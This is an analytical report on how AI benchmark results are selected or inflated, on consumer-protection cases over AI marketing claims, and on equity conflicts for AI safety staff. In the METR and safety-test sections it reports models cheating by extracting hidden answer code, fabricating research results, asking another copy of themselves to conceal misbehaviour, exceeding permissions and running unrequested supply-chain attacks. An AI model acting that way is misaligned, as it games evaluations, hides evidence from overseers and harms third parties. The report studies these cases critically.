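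Private testing also gives developers the questions that users put to their models. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version on the Arena to three, the share of questions they could have collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data, and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can train for this style of test, but weaker evidence of how far doing so would raise a model's Arena ranking.

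The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the ranking. LMArena was defending its main asset, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. But the evidence from the identical copies is hard to dismiss, whoever submitted them.

### Llama 4

Meta ran its private tests just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one developer that tested 27 private versions before making one model public, in second place on the ranking. The Llama 4 model on the Arena was an experimental version of Maverick, different from the one Meta offered for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public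 review and added the downloadable version to the ranking. The entry's full name did contain the word "Experimental", so Meta had partly disclosed the difference, but few readers of a ranking would have understood what the word meant.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was senior, but he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself. He also gave the interview as he left to start a company built on a rival approach. Still, his account fits what Arena's operators had already established about their own ranking.

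A developer that uses a different model for each benchmark can report a set of results that no single product achieves. Suppose version A of an email agent obeys 2% of hidden instructions but leaks private data in 12% of tests, while version B obeys 10% and leaks in 3%. By taking the best figure from each version, the developer can report rates of 2% and 3%, although neither version available to buyers achieves both.

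Many researchers already suspect that developers tune models to rankings. Seven of the eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) were aware of the practice, though their awareness does not show how common it is. The study also warns that specialists in other fields may not know how to judge a benchmark's methods.

### What Arena changed, and who pays the operators

Arena's rules of April 2026 address some of these problems. If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. That should remove most of the luck, much as a second test of the email agent would. A developer that launches a model early on the Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model to the public. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 already included the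 preliminary label but did not require the written confirmation.

Developers can still test several versions privately, see the results and withdraw any version before the test ends. Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every score and a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Under the current rules, new votes can correct a lucky score, but a model that a developer picked or trained to please Arena's voters would keep winning votes after release.

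TNW (2026) reported that Arena still earns revenue from the developers it ranks, which pay according to how much testing they use. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, add Microsoft to the customers LMArena had already named. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimated that another operator, Design Arena, had annualised revenue of about $60 million in July 2026. Most of it comes from a few customers, mainly leading AI developers, which pay for services such as private evaluations and launch-day benchmarking.

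These fees aren't evidence that either operator has favoured a customer, and Arena has made some favouritism easier to catch. It publishes part of its voting data and the software that calculates the rankings, and it records changes of method in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In one entry, Arena explains that a new definition of command-line reliability had shifted many models' scores.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated what such fees might do. Their simulated market had six developers, one benchmark operator and 51 groups of customers, and in some runs language models made the strategic decisions. They compared an ordinary operator with one that charged for submissions. Developers that paid could make up to ten attempts at a benchmark, keep the best score and learn early what new benchmarks would reward.

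In the two runs with language models, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008 in the simulation's units. Dave and colleagues rely on the direction of this change but not its size. That direction was nearly built into the simulation, since the simulated developers kept the best of several noisy scores while satisfaction depended on the models' real abilities. Other results were unstable, such as market concentration, which rose in 30 runs that followed fixed rules, though not by a statistically significant amount, and fell in the two with language models. The simulated operator had no way to mark a paying customer more leniently, so the runs can't show whether fees would tempt a real operator to do so.

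A developer can also pay for the benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the benchmark's maker had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. This does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders have no written terms to check.

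Keeping the questions secret is the usual protection against training on them, though it may not always help. In the main part of their study, Dave and colleagues compared public benchmarks with ones whose questions were all private. With language models making the decisions, private questions narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks. They widened it on the other three, where scores on the private questions depended more on skills the developers had already invested in. Scores on a private medical benchmark, for example, could depend more on general reasoning than on medical knowledge.

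### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

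ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than at maximum effort without them. Runs with the features also cost less at every effort level.

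Both sets of scores are accurate but easy to misuse. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, or about 55 points. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

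OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published before Astra's release, reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations had tripled its scores. Customers can use both features, so a test without them may underestimate the performance customers will get. Other developers' models may also benefit. Strands Agents claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands Agents is promoting its own product, but if the claim is roughly right, ARC-AGI-3 scores depend as much on the harness as on the model.

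ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, and the Provider Adapter is better for estimating what one developer's customers can achieve. Either result could flatter a system if used in the wrong context. In a test of hacking ability, the lower score would be the flattering one because it would make the system look safer.

A special mode can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. On one benchmark reported by R&D World, Sol scored 88.8 as a single model and 91.9 in an "ultra mode" that divides the work among several copies. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0, so the new model added 0.8 points and the mode added another 3.1.

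### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When METR tested Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

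METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The test was already short of long tasks, with only five of its 228 that would take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder noted. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

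A developer free to choose among these numbers could use the largest to impress customers and the smallest to reassure a regulator worried about what the model could do unsupervised. METR published all three in a post that OpenAI had a right to review.

METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerously capable. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, citing the long-term trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluation can therefore depend partly on the developer's own results. If those results had understated Sol's abilities, METR's conclusion could have been too reassuring.

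### From puzzle scores to safety results

Safety tests leave at least as much room for choice, because someone has to decide what counts as unsafe. OpenAI described Astra at its launch as "our most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows what users intend. One test it cited grew out of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

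If the conditions were the same, a fall from 48% to 0% is far too large for chance or the best of ten runs to explain. But OpenAI says Sol ran "without production safeguards" and doesn't specify whether Astra did too. If Astra had extra protection, the comparison measures the safeguards as well as the models. A test with few runs can also miss rare failures, as a buyer's trial can.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite order in a different test. It ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. The Next Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks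 in UK government tests* (2026).

Neither test refutes the other, because they are not directly comparable. They used different tasks, and perhaps different versions of Astra and different safeguards. OpenAI also counted how often a model overstepped, whereas the institute counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. Suppose Sol attempted an attack in 60% of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those, while Astra attempted one in 30% and always succeeded. Sol would score 6% on the institute's measure and Astra 30%, even though Astra tried half as often. These attempt rates are invented, but a model could in this way improve on OpenAI's measure and get worse on the institute's.

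The institute's test gives buyers a reason not to treat 0% as a general rate. Astra stayed within its limits in a test that OpenAI designed after a known failure, and developers can prepare a model for failures they know about. The result supports a claim about that kind of situation, which is much narrower than "our most aligned model". The institute's figure is evidence against reading that phrase as a promise that Astra will stay within its instructions everywhere.

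### When developers publish bad news

Outside tests sometimes confirm developers' results. ARC Prize obtained the 99.9% figure itself, so anyone who doubts it has to question whether the harness is relevant, not whether OpenAI was honest.

Developers also disclose findings that make their systems look worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took this as a good sign about OpenAI's monitoring.

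Publishing bad news hurts a developer less at some times than at others. OpenAI published Sol's 48% while launching Astra, and a poor result for the old model made the new one look better. OpenAI may not have delayed the result deliberately, because it built the test only after the Hugging Face incident. The reports of cheating are stronger counter-evidence, since they concerned a model that OpenAI was already selling or about to sell.

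Voluntary disclosures can't show how much a developer leaves out. A developer that found 20 serious faults and published five would look more candid than one that found two and published both. Counting the unfavourable results in a system card is therefore a poor test of selective reporting.

### Why a gap does not show that pay caused it

If a developer reports a failure rate of 2% and an outside evaluator measures 6%, pay is only one possible explanation. The developer may know better how to set up its own agent, as OpenAI believed it did on ARC-AGI-3, or the evaluator may have tested an earlier version of the system.

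Even deliberate tuning isn't direct evidence that pay influenced anyone. Singh and colleagues found that companies, but not universities, were testing private versions, which fits a commercial motive. But they suspected that only some developers knew the option existed, and large companies have more versions to test. Staff at those companies may also want to beat a rival, please a manager or see years of work recognised. University researchers with no shares have some of the same reasons to present their own methods favourably.

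In his account of Llama 4, LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole group. He did not mention bonuses or shareholdings. Staff who expected that reaction would have had a strong reason not to tune the results. If they tuned them anyway, they may have thought nobody would notice, or feared that weak scores would be punished just as severely.

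To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would need to compare people who do similar work but have different financial stakes. They could test whether the gap between a developer's results and independent ones is wider on benchmarks that count towards staff bonuses than on other benchmarks in the same system card. They could also check whether the gap widens before a share sale and narrows afterwards. Either comparison would require pay details and test results that developers don't normally publish.

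## What happens when marketing claims about AI are checked?

A developer that publishes the best of ten test runs may face only criticism from researchers. But if it uses the result to sell a product, a consumer-protection authority can ask for the evidence. Since 2024, American authorities have asked for evidence from the sellers of a weapons scanner, a face-recognition program, a detector of AI-written text and a tool that drafts clinical notes.

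The official records of these cases are direct evidence about AI companies. They describe what a company told its customers and what testing it had done, which outsiders rarely get to compare. But all four cases ended in settlements, so most of what the records describe is alleged and has not been tested in court. The records can show that a claim went beyond the evidence, but not that a bonus or commission was the reason.

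### Evidence before the claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against deceptive business practices. Under a policy it set out in 1984, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. "Blocks 98% of attacks" is an objective claim because a test could show it is wrong, whereas "the assistant your team will love" is not. The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the product, the cost of testing it, the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would consider adequate. An advertiser that mentions a particular kind of proof, such as independent tests, must have it.

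The FTC can challenge a claim because it is false or because the company lacked evidence for it. *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC's complaint against a seller of face-recognition software, does both. The first count alleges that two statements were false or misleading, including one about how many faces the company had used to train the software. The other counts allege that further statements were false or misleading, "or were not substantiated at the time the representations were made". None of the counts alleges that anyone meant to deceive.

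Suppose a developer advertises that its email agent blocks 98% of attacks, but an engineer tested it only on attacks that had circulated for a year. The FTC could argue that a test on old attacks cannot support a claim about attacks in general, without having to work out the true rate. Even if a proper test later also found 98%, the developer would have made the claim before it had the evidence.

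The rule applies regardless of intent, so it covers an engineer who has convinced herself that a figure is right as well as one who is lying. This makes it much easier to enforce than a rule against fraud. It also means that a finding against a company is only weak evidence that its staff were dishonest.

The rule can also cover selective reporting. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the order against Evolv, which makes the weapons scanner. The order requires qualified people to conduct and evaluate tests objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The results must also support the claim "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so a company under such an order could not rely on an easy test while ignoring a harder one that its product had failed.

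### A scanner with two promises to keep

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from ordinary belongings. According to the FTC, they were in more than 800 schools across 40 states, and schools made up half of the company's business. The FTC alleged that Evolv told customers the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

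In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half the people without a weapon set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 every morning. The scanner had also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles at various schools.

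A seller can make it sound plausible that a scanner detects every weapon and ignores every harmless item by quoting each result from a different setting. The first is true of a scanner that alarms at everything, and the second of one that never alarms. A developer can do much the same by quoting the best scores from two versions of a model. But a school has to choose one setting. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive one in 2023, it acknowledged that the scanner would still miss some knives, produce more false alarms and perhaps need extra staff.

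A federal court approved the settlement in December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it paid no fine. The order bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

The order left out schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The FTC presumably thought these schools had seen enough to judge the product for themselves. That is reasonable for false alarms, which a school would notice in the first week. It is less convincing for missed weapons, because a 30-day trial may pass without anyone bringing a knife to school, and staff may never hear about one that gets through.

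Evolv described the case differently in a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, saying the FTC had questioned its past marketing and not the "core efficacy" of its products. The order does restrict what Evolv may claim, and it does not require changes to the scanner. But this distinction would hardly reassure a school that bought the scanner because it believed the marketing.

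### Zero bias and 98% accuracy

IntelliVision advertised its face-recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias" and told trade customers that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In 2019, 2022 and 2023, it had sent the software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests such programs and publishes the results. According to the FTC's complaint, the error rates differed by sex and region of birth. By December 2023, the software was not among the 100 best the agency had tested at recognising that two pictures showed the same person.

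IntelliVision had also claimed that it trained the software on millions of faces. According to the complaint, it used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. That may have produced millions of images, but a hundred altered pictures of one person contain much less information about how faces differ than pictures of a hundred people do.

The company made these claims on its website for about five years despite the published test results. The people who installed the software in home security systems could have looked up the results, but they would have needed to know that the tests existed and how to read the results. A public test is more useful to buyers if somebody is responsible for comparing its results with the advertising.

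The FTC voted 5-0 to approve a final order that bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to fake images without competent and reliable testing.

Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text. The FTC alleged that the developers of the underlying model had trained or tuned it to work only on academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even a careful test on academic essays would not have shown these customers how well the program worked on marketing copy.

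The FTC's final order, approved 3–0, requires Workado to have evidence for a claim when it makes it and to keep that evidence. The proposed order also required the company to post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Posting the description would help buyers more than a ban on unsupported claims alone, because they could see before paying what kind of text the company had tested.

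### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells hospitals a program that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the AI presents as fact. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals had been sending the company live patient data. The attorney general's investigation found that the company's accuracy figures "were likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

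To be about 95% confident that an AI system's severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. At five minutes per output, that would take 25,000 hours. A hospital that checked 1,000 outputs would probably find no severe errors even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000.

The rate also depends on what counts as severe. If the program writes that a patient takes a drug once a day when she takes it twice, one doctor might call the error severe and another might not. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it had used an independently developed system for grading errors and that the industry had no common standard. It denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. It also objected that the agreement concerned only how it reported errors and did not mention the safety of its products.

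Texas law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation, but Pieces paid none, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). It agreed not to make unsubstantiated claims, to tell customers about known risks, and to explain how it defines and calculates any measurement it advertises.

Lawyers disagree about whether an independent auditor has to check the figures. Privacy World describes a duty to advertise only measurements that an independent auditor has substantiated. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes the audit as an alternative to explaining the measurements. If Kelley Drye is right, Pieces can meet the requirement by explaining its figure, without having anyone verify it. Buyers would then know what Pieces meant by a "severe" error but would have to trust its count of them.

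Pieces's duties under the settlement run through 2029 (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). But Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end them after one year if the company asked.

### Which claims reach a regulator

The FTC has continued to bring such cases under the Trump administration. Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 against companies that allegedly exaggerated or invented what their AI could do. Many of the recent cases involve claims made to other businesses, which the rule protects as well as households. The FTC has also pursued vendors that supplied other companies with deceptive sales pitches or answers to customers' questions.

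In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they said used AI. That March, it announced a settlement with Air AI over false promises about earnings and refunds, and over claims about how well its services worked. National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) puts the judgment at $18 million, but the company and its owners could not afford that and had to pay only $50,000, or about 0.3%. These two cases had less to do with safety than the four earlier ones, but the Air AI case shows that the penalty for a false claim can depend on how much the seller can afford to pay.

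The FTC has retreated from cases about how AI products could be misused. In December 2025, it set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the agency will still act when companies make false statements about their products. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that would also treat some hidden distortions of an AI system's answers as deceptive, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*.

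About a dozen cases a year cannot show how common false claims are, because regulators do not pick companies at random. The challenged claims by Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces all contained a figure or an absolute promise, such as "all weapons" or "zero bias". Claims of that kind are the easiest to test. A phrase like "our most aligned model" is harder to refute, so a company that fears the FTC could make its claims vaguer instead of more accurate. None of the four companies is a leading developer of general-purpose models, so these cases do not show whether the leading developers are more careful.

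Enforcement is also slow. IntelliVision began making its claims in late 2018, and the FTC announced its complaint in December 2024. By then, the people who had sold the software could have changed jobs.

The first order often does a company little harm beyond embarrassment and lost sales. Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces paid no fines. The penalty is larger if a company breaks the order. IntelliVision could face up to $51,744 for each later violation, according to the FTC. Such orders are better at stopping a company from repeating a false claim than from making one in the first place, unless other companies heed the warning.

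### How Evolv paid its executives

Enforcement orders rarely describe how a company pays the people who make its claims. The order against Evolv requires the company to keep records of each worker's name, job title, dates of service and reason for leaving, but not of their pay. The required records would therefore not show whether salespeople on commission made bolder claims than salaried colleagues.

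Listed companies disclose some information about what determines their senior executives' pay. Evolv Technologies told its shareholders that executive bonuses for 2022 depended on revenue, gross margin, manufacturing goals and net promoter score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend a product. It listed no separate target for missed weapons or false alarms. The net promoter score gave executives some reason to care about faults, but only those that schools noticed.

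The company also granted executives some shares that depended on meeting a target for bookings, meaning new orders from customers. The target period overlaps with the contracts that the FTC later let some schools cancel. But these shares were a tiny part of the executives' pay. The chief executive, Peter George, had total pay of $3.8 million, of which these shares made up $13,250 at the target level. His annual bonus was $337,725, and most of the rest, about $3 million, came from ordinary share awards and options.

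Anil Chitkara, a co-founder, earned $272,055 in commissions for 2021, more than his salary of $245,505. He later became chief growth officer and received a one-time bonus of about $1.25 million in 2022 for his contributions and wider duties.

These figures show that the company's top executives had a conflict of interest. They do not show that George or Chitkara wrote or approved the claims about the scanner, or that executives on a flat salary would have marketed it differently. The FTC's order did not require Evolv to change its bonuses. Boardroom Alpha, which summarises companies' filings, reports that executives' cash bonuses for 2025 depended on revenue, free cash flow and a measure of profit. The order may still have changed their incentives, because an unsupported claim could now cost the company much more.

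### Tesla's names for its software

Tesla's driver-assistance software can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. For years, the company sold it under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading customers. It objected to the names and to statements on Tesla's website, including one that the system was designed to make trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat.

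Tesla replied that it had clearly told drivers to supervise the software. It also argued that the department had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the US Constitution protected them as free speech. The dispute was about whether an accurate warning can correct a misleading name. A careful buyer would learn from the warning to watch the road, but many people would hear only the name.

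Unlike the four earlier cases, this one went to a hearing. In December 2025, the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been misleading. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of the company's licences to make and sell cars in California. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and said it would suspend sales only if Tesla did not correct its marketing in time. In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, so the suspension would not go ahead. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name of its other product.

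Tesla pointed out that no customer had complained in the case, and reportedly sued to overturn the finding. The absence of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was misled. A driver who trusts the software too much may never crash, or may crash and blame herself.

Tesla has also defended the software with crash figures. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.29 million miles that Tesla drivers travelled without it. It gave the national average as one for every 670,000 miles. By these figures, cars using Autopilot went more than ten times as far between crashes as the average American car.

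Critics object to the comparison because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer. Suppose a car crashes once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads, and that the software makes no difference to either rate. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways, but only 30% of their unassisted miles, the figures would look like this:

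| Driving | Crashes in 10 million miles | Average distance between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 6.5 | 1.5 million miles |
| Without the software | 15.5 | 650,000 miles |

Even if the software did nothing, it would appear to cut crashes by more than half. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and their owners may drive differently. Tesla counted only crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure included milder ones.

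Some of Tesla's choices work against it. It counted a crash under Autopilot even if the driver had switched the software off up to five seconds before the impact, and it has since published separate figures for motorways and other roads. The software could still make driving safer, and the critics' argument does not show that it makes driving more dangerous. But even a large benefit would not have answered the department's complaint, because a car can be safer with the software and a watchful driver and still be unable to drive itself.

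### Musk's share award

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could give its chief executive, Elon Musk, about 424 million shares in 12 equal blocks. The proxy statement that Tesla filed for the vote sets two conditions for each block. The company's market value has to reach a new level, starting at $2 trillion and ending at $8.5 trillion, and Tesla has to meet one more of 12 operating targets. Four of the targets concern products:

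- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to its driver-assistance software
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

The other eight operating targets are for annual profit before certain costs, from $50 billion to $400 billion. Musk can meet the operating targets in any order, so he could earn several blocks without reaching the subscription target.

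Even so, the award gives him a direct reason to want more people to pay for the software and more robotaxis on the road. None of the 12 targets is a crash rate, so the award encourages safety only as far as customers, investors and regulators notice it. Serious accidents would probably reduce subscriptions and the share price, and could lead regulators to take robotaxis off the road.

The award cannot explain the claims in the California case, because the department made its accusations more than three years before shareholders approved it. Musk already had an interest in Tesla's sales by then because he owned a large part of the company. The award matters more for Tesla's future claims. If the company exaggerates how well its robotaxis drive, some of the resulting growth could count towards Musk's pay.

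### Test miles at Uber

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Press reports that year, based largely on unnamed employees, described pressure to accumulate test miles and bonuses in the self-driving unit tied to mileage targets. If they are right, Uber was rewarding what is easiest to count in testing. Drivers and managers can log more miles by sticking to easy roads and not stopping to investigate strange manoeuvres, so the total can be a poor guide to how well the car would handle a pedestrian crossing in the dark.

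The bonuses have been reported but not proven. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the person supervising the car had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks and poor oversight of its test drivers, which it attributed to a weak safety culture. A company can have these problems without paying anyone by the mile, so to find out whether the bonuses made them worse, an investigator would need the terms of the bonus plan and a comparison of how often staff reported faults or stopped tests before and after it began.

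## Does owning company shares bias an AI developer's safety staff?

Most safety staff at leading AI developers receive much of their pay in shares. Nobody has published a comparison of AI safety staff who hold equity with similar colleagues who don't. The evidence about AI developers consists of company filings, press reports and a few well-known departures. Researchers have measured the effects of shareholding only at ordinary listed companies, where they studied executives' shares and misstated accounts. Those studies are mostly observational, and their results conflict.

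### How much of the pay is equity?

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, writes that this pay was projected to reach 46% of the company's revenue in 2025. The share was 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook before they went public.

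OpenAI's British company gave its 110 staff £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares in 2025, according to its accounts (BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*), so about two thirds of their pay was equity. These figures cover every kind of job, and a few very large awards may have raised them. But OpenAI also offered equity, on top of $555,000 a year, when it advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior job concerned with AI risk.

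Anthropic grants employees restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once certain conditions are met. For most units, one condition is four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. A second condition depended on the company's stock-market listing, which regulators cleared on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Before that date, a tester could have completed the required service and still been waiting for her shares. A finding that delayed the listing would have delayed her colleagues' shares as well as her own. There is no evidence that anyone held back a finding to avoid such a delay.

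Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of equity by June 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). In April 2026, Anthropic arranged a sale in which selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold shares at $25.91 each (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*). The company later listed at $83 a share, so an employee who kept shares worth $2 million in April held about $6.4 million in November. Her conflict of interest had more than tripled, although her job had not changed.

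Anthropic's listing makes it easier for employees to sell shares, but not immediately. Most holders face restrictions for up to 180 days (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Some could sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the annual results, according to IBTimes UK, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A tester under these restrictions who finds a serious fault can't protect herself by selling most of her shares before the fault becomes public. American law also forbids employees to trade on important unpublished information about the company. OpenAI's staff may have to wait longer for a public market, because the company is not expected to list before 2027 (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*).

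### What one finding could cost its author

Suppose the engineer who tests the email agent has $2 million of unvested equity, and her latest finding has a 10% chance of cutting the share price by 20%. If the price falls, she loses $400,000, so her expected loss is $40,000.

Most findings would cost her much less:

| Finding | Chance of a fall in the share price | Size of the fall | Expected cost to her |
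|---|---|---|---|
| A fault the developer can fix before release | 1% | 1% | $200 |
| A fault that may delay a launch | 10% | 5% | $10,000 |
| A fault that may stop a flagship product | 10% | 20% | $40,000 |
| A fault that may threaten the company | 30% | 50% | $300,000 |

The percentages are invented, but they show where equity is most likely to matter. Shares give a tester little reason to slant routine results and a much stronger reason to doubt the rare result that could stop a release. Few testers will ever produce a finding that cuts the company's value by 20%, which would be a loss of $300 billion at Anthropic's listing value of about $1.5 trillion.

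The risk of losing her job may influence her as much as the risk of a fall in the share price. If reporting the fault carries a 2% chance that she will have to leave before her equity vests, the expected loss is another $40,000. Paying her in cash instead of shares would not remove this loss if the cash also vested over four years.

A tester can also lose money by staying silent. If an unreported fault has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that halves the share price, keeping quiet costs her $100,000 in expectation. If she thought only about her shares, she would then report it. Equity therefore gives her a financial reason to report faults that would probably come to light and hurt the company while she still owns shares, but to keep quiet about faults that would mostly hurt other people or emerge after she has sold.

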